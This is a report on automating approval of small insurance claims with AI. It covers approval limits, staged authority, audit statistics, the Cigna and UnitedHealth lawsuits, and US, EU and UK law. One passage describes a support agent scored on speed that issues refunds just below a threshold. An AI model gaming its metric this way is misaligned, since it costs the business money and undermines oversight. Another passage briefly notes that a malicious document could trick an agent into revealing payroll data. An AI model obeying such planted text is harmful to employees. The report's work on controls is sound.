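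FINRA also describes how a broker can raise a threshold temporarily if someone approves the increase, records the reason and makes sure the old value returns. After a storm, an insurer could likewise raise the daily total for food-spoilage claims in the affected region for three days, after which the payment service would restore the old limit. The limits for theft and vet's bills would not change.

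Some brokers use soft blocks as well, which hold an order until an employee reviews it and records the reason for releasing it. The example insurer might set a soft limit at $80,000 a day and a hard limit at $100,000. It should test both with dummy payments, because otherwise a broken limit will go unnoticed until a fault exceeds it.

### From trial run to automatic approval

Giving the system authority gradually, as in the trial period described earlier, also makes faults easier to contain. IMDA recommends starting with trained users, restricted tools or lower-risk systems. For claims, this could mean starting with one product and a low approval limit. The conditions below are examples for an insurer that tolerates an error rate of up to 5%.

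| Stage | What the system may do | Condition for moving forward | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running alongside | Record an answer that handlers don't see | At most 38 overpayments in 1,000 audited decisions | |
| Approval with review | Propose a payment that a person must approve | The same result on 1,000 new claims, and reviewers catch at least 60% of inserted test claims | Audits suggest an error rate above 5% |
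| Automatic approval | Pay up to $100, then $250, then $500 | The same result on 1,000 claims in the next size band | A stop that nobody can explain, a wrong answer on a test claim or an alarm from the audit |

Finding 38 or fewer errors in 1,000 random claims shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%. A system with a true error rate of 3% would pass this test about 94% of the time. The insurer should set a separate tolerance for underpayments, since otherwise a system could pass by paying customers too little.

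The example insurer receives 1,000 claims in about three days, but it should spread the sample over several months, because three days in June will include no claims for frozen pipes. During the second stage, auditors still need to decide the claims without seeing the AI's answer.

Some claims professionals would demand much more. Insurance Post's *Building trust in AI one claims decision at a time*, an account of a roundtable held with the software vendor Shift Technology, describes a test in which an AI system took a date of loss from an email that didn't exist. The participant who had run the test wanted a "99.9% test rate" before considering daily use. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 claims without an error. The 99.9% standard is sensible for reading a date that software can check against the file. Applied to whole decisions, it would rule out people too,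 since the experts in *InsClaimBench* got the amount right only 96.3% of the time.

Reducing the system's authority should require less evidence than expanding it, but reviewing every claim for a week would cost the example insurer $46,000 and require about 21 reviewers, whom it may no longer employ. It is usually better to withdraw authority only for the affected product, or to lower the limit for that product until an audit has found the cause.

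### Retesting after an update

A system trusted to approve claims can suddenly become less accurate when the insurer or its supplier changes the model. IMDA advises organisations to define what triggers a new review, such as a model update, a changed tool, a different business environment, worse performance or new regulation. It suggests a lighter process for small changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model. But changing one sentence in a claims system's prompt could alter how it applies every deductible, so the insurer should run its test claims after every change, however minor.

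An insurer can compare two versions of the system cheaply by running both on the same 2,000 past claims and auditing only those where the payments differ. Suppose they differ on 40 claims, and auditors find that the new version is right on 30 and the old one on 10. The new version makes 20 fewer errors, an improvement of one percentage point, and at $20 per audited claim the test costs $800. The test doesn't measure errors that both versions make, so it can't replace a regular audit.

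The insurer can then give the new version 5% of live claims, or about 16 a day. If the update contained the fault that raises the error rate to 30%, two weeks of errors would cost about $9,300 instead of $186,000. Knight also released its code in stages over several days, but nobody confirmed that each server had received it. An insurer should have every server report its version and should delete unused code. If an outside supplier runs the model, the contract should require notice before any change to the model.

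### Dayos's tiers and Terminal 3's ceiling

Two companies in IMDA's framework show different ways of fixing an agent's authority. Both accounts describe the companies' designs and give no error rates.

Dayos, whose IT support agent appeared earlier, assigned authority by type of task. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type in one of the three tiers described earlier. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the tasks it keeps for people as safeguards improve.

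Dayos audits its automatic tickets "biweekly", which could mean every two weeks or twice a week. If the example insurer relied only on audits every two weeks, a fault that began just after one could run for 14 days and cost $186,000. With audits twice a week, it might run for three or four days and cost about $47,000. A small insurance payment would probably not qualify for the automatic tier under Dayos's three questions, because it is hard to reverse.

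Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so a malicious document can't trick it into revealing them.

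A ceiling on total payments works well for payroll because the company knows roughly what it will owe. If base salaries come to $1 million and the ceiling is 5% higher, faults can't cause more than $50,000 in overspending. Claims vary with the weather, so an insurer needs a wider margin, which leaves more room for errors. In both cases, a ceiling doesn't prevent mistakes that leave the total unchanged, such as paying two employees each other's salaries.

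### Must a person approve every payment?

IMDA's framework supports both sides of this question. It lists making payments among the irreversible actions for which an organisation may want human approval, but it also describes a level of oversight at which a person approves only payments above a set amount. These passages are compatible, because the first gives examples of possible checkpoints and the second describes one way to arrange them. The framework also states that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It neither forbids nor recommends paying the $180 bicycle claim automatically.

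Lemonade and Allianz's German pet insurance business pay some claims without a person's approval. Many claims managers would prefer AI to stop before approving a claim. In *Claims AI’s safest first win*, the trade journalist Kiernan Green (2026) argues that AI should gather the evidence and leave the decision and the amount to an adjuster. Rob Galbraith, a former insurance innovation leader whom Green interviews, points out that adjusters spend much of their time collecting information from eight to twelve sources. AI can do this work, and if it summarises a document badly, the adjuster can correct the mistake before it affects the customer. Davis (2026) reports the same preference in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*.

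It is unclear how widely claims staff hold this view. Sedgwick (2026), which administers claims for insurers, reports that 75% of claims professionals believe AI needs human oversight, but "oversight" could mean anything from approving every payment to doing a monthly audit.

According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, Allianz Partners cut processing from days to minutes while people still made the decisions, so speed alone is a weak argument for automatic approval. Cost is a stronger argument, because reviewing all of the example insurer's claims would cost far more than the overpayments it prevented. Galbraith gives the denial of a claim, where the customer bears the cost of a mistake, as an example of a decision that needs a person.

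Prior approval would also help reviewers notice a repeated fault quickly, a benefit this comparison of costs leaves out. If 30% of claims were overpaid, a reviewer who decided 16 claims a day and caught 60% of the errors would find about three on the first day. But the insurer can get most of this protection without reviewing every claim. Suppose people review 20 random claims each day, before payment, and the system stops if they find three or more overpayments that day. This would catch the fault on the first day 73% of the time and within two days 92% of the time, with about two false alarms a year.

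The 20 daily reviews would cost $146,000 a year, compared with $2.4 million for reviewing everything, and would also prevent about $20,000 of ordinary overpayments. If the fault would otherwise run for 14 days, the reviews break even when such faults happen about three times every four years. A well-tested system should fail less often than that, so the insurer should first try hourly test claims and automatic checks, which cost much less.

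The managers' remaining argument is that if nobody approved a payment, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. Terminal 3's arrangement partly addresses this, because a named director approves the limits before each run. An insurer could similarly require a manager to sign off each product's approval limit and total limit, and to renew them after every major update. That manager would be responsible for the authority given to the system, but not for decisions on individual claims.

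### Refunds, expenses and credit

Other businesses face the same choice when they let software approve payments. Whether the reasoning for small claims applies to them depends on how severe a single error is, whether they can reverse it, how easily they can detect errors and how many decisions they make.

| Decision | Severity of one error | Getting the money back | How errors come to light | Volume |
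|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small insurance claim | Up to $500 | Rarely worth the cost | Mostly audits | High |
| Customer refund | Up to the price paid | Sometimes possible | The retailer's sales and returns records | High |
| Staff expense | Usually small | Often possible through later payments | Card records and managers | Moderate |
| Consumer loan | Most of the loan, and harm to the borrower | Debt collection | Missed payments, often months later | High |

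A retailer knows what a customer paid and can usually check whether the goods came back. An insurer has weaker evidence about a stolen bicycle, so automatic approval is easier to justify for small refunds than for small claims. The main danger with refunds is a badly chosen goal. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold. A company that scores its support agent on how fast it closes complaints should expect too many refunds just below that threshold. It needs a total limit per customer as well as a limit per refund.

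Staff expenses are the easiest case. The employer knows its claimants, can compare receipts with company card records and may be able to deduct an overpayment from a later reimbursement. Employees also have more to lose. If dismissal would cost an employee $20,000, a company that catches 60% of the false claims it checks can deter a $150 fraud by checking about 1.2% of claims. For an insurance customer facing a $2,000 penalty, the figure was 12%. A small random audit may therefore be enough to deter expense fraud, as long as employees know about it.

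This reasoning doesn't apply to consumer credit, even if the amounts are the same. A lender that wrongly approves a $500 loan can lose most of the $500, rather than $150. It also can't tell whether the approval was right by auditing the file the next day, because a borrower who looked safe may lose their job and a risky one may repay. Suppose a lender approves 329 such loans a day, and a fault raises the share of borrowers who will never repay from 3% to 30%. If the first payments are due after 30 days, the lender will have made about $1.3 million of additional bad loans before anyone misses a payment.

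Approving a loan can also hurt the customer. A customer who is overpaid on an insurance claim is usually no worse off, but a borrower who can't repay may face fees, a damaged credit record and debt collectors. An insurer can protect customers by letting software approve claims and having a person review every claim that might be refused. A lender that did the same would still expose borrowers to the software's mistaken approvals.

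IMDA's one example from a bank is a cautious use of agents by OCBC in Singapore. The agents draft memos on where private-banking customers' wealth came from, but they make no credit decisions, and people approve the results. This is weak evidence about small consumer credit, because wealthy clients' finances are more complicated than a $500 loan. Many lenders already approve small loans automatically, perhaps for good reasons. They still need evidence from loans that have had time to go bad, and a limit on how many new loans they make while they wait for it.

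## What the law requires, and why refusals are treated differently

A common design lets software approve insurance claims but never refuse them. The software pays a claim that passes every check and refers the others to a person, who can pay, reduce or refuse them. Allianz appears to follow this design for food-spoilage claims in Australia, while Lemonade's bot can also decline claims.

### The case for an approve-only system

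A wrong approval costs the insurer money, which it spreads across its customers through premiums. If the example insurer has 300,000 policyholders, its $540,000 of overpayments adds about $1.80 a year to each premium. But the harm from a wrong refusal falls entirely on one person. A tenant who has just lost a bicycle and is wrongly refused $180 for it has to work out that the refusal was a mistake, then argue with the company that wrote the policy.

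The insurer also has less reason to look for wrong refusals, because they save it money unless the customer complains. Suppose the example insurer's software proposes to refuse 6,000 claims a year that would each pay $200 if approved, and is wrong about 10% of them. Reviewing all 6,000 would cost $120,000. If reviewers caught 60% of the mistakes, the insurer would also pay $72,000 to 360 customers, so the review would leave it $192,000 worse off.

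Spending $120,000 on reviews to correct $72,000 of mistakes is worthwhile only if a dollar wrongly withheld from a customer counts for at least 1.67 times as much as a dollar of the insurer's costs. Giving the customer's dollar that extra weight is reasonable, since people buy insurance against losses they would find hard to bear. But this is a judgement about fairness, and an insurer that decided everything by cost might never make it. That is a good reason for the law to intervene in refusals and leave most approvals to the insurer.

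The main argument against an approve-only system is that some refusals need no judgement. If a policy lapsed in March and the theft happened in June, waiting three days for a person to confirm the refusal helps nobody. However, the software may have misread the date or missed a premium payment, and it is unlikely to notice its own error. Instead of refusing the claim, it could tell the customer at once that the policy appears to have lapsed and ask for any correction, while a person makes the final decision.

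### What happens to a referred claim

An approve-only system can still harm the customers whose claims it refers to a human reviewer. They wait longer, and the reviewer knows that the software found something doubtful about their claim.

Stacie Sutter, an executive at a hospital billing company, told TechTarget that health insurers now approve straightforward treatment requests automatically, so their physicians review only the rest rather than a random sample. She argues that doctors and hospitals can't tell what the software checks for, so they may spend time adding clinical detail without knowing whether it will help.

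Insurers reply that AI doesn't deny claims. Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Sutter accepts that this is technically true.

Both sides can be right. Suppose two groups of customers each file 10,000 valid claims. The software approves 95% of the first group's claims but only 80% of the second group's, perhaps because it reads receipts in their language less accurately, and it sends the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the valid claims they see from each group, which makes 25 wrong refusals in the first group and 100 in the second. People made all of these refusals and treated both groups alike, but the second group has four times as many because the software sent four times as many of its claims to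 review.

Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests that the software referred and those it didn't. This would help, but referred claims should have a higher refusal rate if the software works well. To find out whether referral itself makes reviewers stricter, an insurer could give reviewers some claims that the software would have approved, unidentified among their other work. It could then compare their decisions on these claims with their decisions on similar ones marked as referred.

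### Reducing a claim is partly refusing it

A system that only approves claims can still underpay them. In an earlier example, the software wrongly deducted $60 for wear. The insurer's records would have shown an approval, although the tenant lost a third of the money. An insurer that wants people to make all refusals therefore has to refer reductions to them too.

The software can subtract a fixed deductible or apply a stated maximum without referring the claim to a person, even though the customer receives less than the loss, because neither step involves judgement. A deduction for wear, or a finding that the bicycle was worth less than claimed, should go to a person.

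The insurer can avoid most of the delay by paying the undisputed amount at once. The tenant would receive $120 today while a handler decides on the other $60. The insurer should make clear in the accompanying message that the payment isn't final, because otherwise many customers will assume it has made its decision and give up on the rest.

Repeated requests for documents can have the same effect as a refusal. If a customer stops replying after the third request, the insurer keeps the money without having refused the claim. An insurer should count abandoned claims alongside refusals and have a person look at a sample of them.

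### The Cigna lawsuit

Requiring a person to make the refusal offers little protection if that person refuses claims in bulk. Cigna, a large American health insurer, is accused of allowing this with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The system checks whether Cigna covers the treatment for the diagnosis on a claim.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica article, reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. Patients then sued, alleging that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

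Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna said it designed PxDx to speed up the approval of covered treatment. It said the system sends claims that don't meet its published criteria to medical directors, who check the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. Cigna added that its directors can overturn a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the treatment was necessary.

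By Cigna's own account, PxDx is close to an approve-only system. The main dispute is whether the doctors who use it are making a decision. The health plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicts with the plain language of the plan.

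This was a ruling on whether the case could continue, so the court has not found that the allegations are true. Drozd allowed some plaintiffs to pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in plan members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna, he did so because they couldn't point to plan terms that required it to cover their treatment.

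Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that it had handled their requests. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter and that these three had no such letters, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A customer who doesn't know how an insurer reached its decision will often have the same difficulty.

On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides signed in August proposed that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and lists the court's existing trial date as 30 November 2027. A parallel case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

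### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

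The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and calls that claim a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has left the question for later, according to its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

A program can heavily influence decisions without making them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. An employee could therefore overrule the prediction for one patient, but not for many without risking discipline.

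Social media posts often claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably well below 90%. The complaint's figures are still worrying, because they mean appeals corrected fewer than one denial in 500.

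The Minnesota court also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding does not show whether the increase was caused by the program, new instructions to staff or a different mix of requests.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because UnitedHealth had told members in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it meant the program to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth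 does not have to disclose the source code.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth's program, faces a similar lawsuit.

Both lawsuits depend heavily on what the insurers promised. An insurer that tells customers "an experienced handler reviews every claim" while its staff only monitor totals could face the same kind of argument over a bicycle claim. Damages may also go beyond the refused claims. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth's customers overpaid for their policies because they didn't get the claims review they had paid for. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence against this theory, based on a doctrine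 that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

### American rules

US states regulate most insurance, and their strictest rules on automated decisions concern health care. NFP, an insurance broker and consultancy, quotes the Californian provision at issue in the Cigna case. The provision allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to "deny or modify" a request for care on the grounds of medical necessity. Drozd held that the federal law on employers' benefit plans doesn't expressly override it.

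Another California law, SB 1120, has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds since January 2025. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually since July 2026. These laws apply to health insurers and the companies that review requests for them.

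None of the three states' laws requires a person to approve a request, so a health insurer can let software approve care while staff only monitor it. But a qualified person has to decide each refusal. The word "delay" in California's law makes it less clear whether software may refer a request to a doctor, because referral makes the patient wait. Since the law also requires a doctor to decide, the sensible reading is that ordinary referral is lawful but leaving a request in a queue indefinitely isn't.

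These laws don't protect the tenant with the stolen bicycle. They also don't cover health insurance refusals that involve no judgement about medical necessity, such as Cigna's refusal of one plaintiff's claim because of a missing or invalid code.

A Florida bill would have gone much further by requiring human review of all claim denials, but it would not have restricted automatic approvals. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports that the bill passed the state's House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, and that Florida has no rules specifically on AI in insurance. The bill's sponsor, Hillary Cassel, wanted a qualified person to verify any information from AI before a claim was denied. Industry representatives replied that insurers are already legally responsible for their claims decisions, with or without AI.

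General insurance law applies to small property claims. Most states have a law against unfair claims practices, based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate. These laws typically forbid insurers to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. They also typically forbid insurers to delay payment once it is clear that they owe the money, which favours automatic approval.

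The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and roughly half the states have since issued it, some with changes. It applies to insurers licensed in those states and covers their whole business, including the payment of claims, so it applies to automatic approvals. It explains how regulators expect insurers to comply with existing laws and does not create new ones. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for its use of AI that sets out who is responsible and how the insurer will test its systems, keep records and check outside suppliers.

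Under the bulletin, insurers should have stronger controls where customers face a greater risk of unlawful harm, and the extent of human involvement in the final decision is one factor in setting them. Monitoring is therefore probably enough when small claims are approved automatically, provided the insurer can show a regulator the rest of its programme. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for automatic refusals.

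State regulators are also piloting an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 12 states, according to PYMNTS, to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection. Examiners can ask about any use of AI in claims, including automatic approvals. The tool gathers information but does not set a standard for when a person must approve a payment. Regulators could learn a lot by asking for the audited error rates that insurers don't publish.

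### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article binds the organisation responsible for the decision, which for an insurance claim is normally the insurer.

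There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where an insurer relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer give their side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. It must also tell customers that it makes automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic behind them. Allianz has updated its privacy notices to explain when it may handle a case fully automatically, and says customers can always reach a human contact.

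If software alone refuses a valid claim, the refusal clearly falls within Article 22, because it denies the customer money owed under a contract. It is much less clear whether Article 22 covers a full approval, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not ruled directly on that question.

The best argument that Article 22 covers full approvals is that they have "legal effects". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, these include effects on someone's rights under a contract, and a $180 payment settles what the insurer owes under the insurance contract. The article makes no exception for small amounts or favourable decisions. The argument against is that the article is meant to protect people from harm by automated decisions, and a tenant who receives everything they asked for has nothing to contest.

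The history of the law supports the more cautious view, that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to full approvals. The directive that preceded the GDPR expressly allowed automated decisions that satisfied a customer's request under a contract, but the GDPR left this exception out. Germany then wrote a similar one into section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which allows automated decisions on insurance benefits if the insurer grants the customer's request. German legislators would hardly have needed it if Article 22 never applied to full approvals.

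In Germany, section 37 largely permits approve-only systems. Elsewhere in the EU, an insurer can argue that automatic approval is necessary to perform the contract. The data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, but they accept that routine human involvement can be impractical when the volume is very large, citing an employer with tens of thousands of job applications. An insurer with 120,000 small claims a year could make a similar argument, though a regulator might reply that insurers managed with claims handlers for decades.

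Claims that involve a person's health are harder to automate. If the decision relies on health data, Article 22 generally requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A vet's bill doesn't trigger this requirement, because an animal's illness isn't health data about its owner. This makes pet insurance claims among the easier ones to automate in Europe.

Having someone monitor totals does not exempt an insurer from Article 22. The data protection authorities count human involvement only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision actually considers it. Where the article applies, monitoring alone is not enough, and customers must also be able to have a person review their own claim.

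### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in a December 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for the automated part, because the lender could argue that a person had made its decision and SCHUFA could argue that it hadn't decided anything.

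The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score. Suppose an outside company scores claims and the insurer's reviewers refuse 98% of those that score above 0.9. The reviewers draw strongly on the score, so the scoring company may be making an automated decision under Article 22 each time it produces a score. If the reviewers refuse only 30% of those claims after looking for other evidence, the argument that the score is itself a decision is much weaker.

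The judgment is less directly relevant when the insurer calculates the score itself, because customers already know which company is responsible. Even so, an insurer would be unwise to rely on a reviewer who almost never departs from the software's recommendation. Earlier evidence on automation bias suggests reviewers can start following the software this closely without anyone intending it.

The judgment doesn't mean that referring a claim to a person counts as refusing it. A score that only sends a claim to a person for a fresh decision has a smaller effect than one that practically settles the claim. But a long delay in that decision might still affect someone significantly, such as a family waiting for money to replace its food.

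### The EU AI Act and the insurance supervisor

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. For insurance, the list includes systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance. Deciding a claim under an existing policy is a different activity, and the list doesn't mention property, travel, motor or pet insurance. Software that decides the bicycle claim is therefore not high-risk.

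Health insurers have to be more careful, because if claims software also produces a score that the insurer uses to set next year's premium, that use could fall under the list. Another entry covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, including health care. This could include some decisions in a public health insurance scheme.

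The duties for these listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Companies that develop or use a high-risk system will then have to make sure that people can understand, override and stop it. The Act won't require a person to approve each ordinary decision, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification. Monitoring could therefore be enough if the monitor has the skill and power to intervene.

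Since August 2026, the company that develops a claims chatbot has had to make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies even if the system isn't high-risk, and whether the chatbot approves or refuses the claim.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, covered AI uses outside the high-risk list in an opinion of August 2025. The opinion creates no new law but explains to those supervisors what they should expect of insurers under existing insurance rules. These expectations cover fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations for customers, human oversight and accuracy, and they depend on how much harm the system could do.

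The opinion covers automatic approval of small claims. With a $500 limit, an insurer could probably justify monitoring the system instead of having a person approve each claim, because the amounts are small and customers who are paid in full lose nothing. The insurer would still have to show that its monitoring works and that it keeps adequate records. Singapore's voluntary framework, described earlier, allows similar flexibility.

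### The United Kingdom's 2025 changes

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions have been in force since February 2026.

The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless one of the three exceptions applied. The new rule generally allows them if the company tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A British insurer therefore no longer has to argue that automatic approval of a theft claim is necessary for the contract. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

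The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". A monitor who never opens the claim can hardly provide that involvement, and neither can a doctor who approves a batch of refusals in seconds. As in the EU, it is unclear whether paying a claim in full counts as a significant decision, because the British test also depends on legal or similarly significant effects.

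The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British insurers treat customers, has separate rules that require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. These rules apply whether a person or software decides a claim.

### Is monitoring alone enough?

The answers below apply only if the insurer pays in full every claim its software approves. Where the law is unsettled, they give the more likely interpretation.

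| Rule | Who is bound | Status | Enough for full approvals? | Enough for refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care laws in California, Texas and Arizona | Health insurers and their review companies | In force | Yes | No, for medical necessity |
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers in states that issued it | In use as guidance | Probably, within a written programme | Hard to justify |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Insurers, and possibly companies that score claims | In force | No, if the article applies | No |
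| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users of listed systems | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, since most claims systems are not listed | Yes, for the same reason |
| EIOPA opinion | National supervisors | Published, not binding | Probably, for small claims | Hard to justify |
| UK data protection law | Insurers | In force since February 2026 | No, if the decision is significant | No |

Where the law requires more than monitoring for an approval, the additional requirements are fairly cheap to meet. Suppose the example insurer tells all 120,000 customers that software decided their claim and that they can ask for a person to review it. If 1% ask, the insurer has to carry out 1,200 reviews a year, which cost $24,000. Reviewing every claim before payment would cost $2.4 million.
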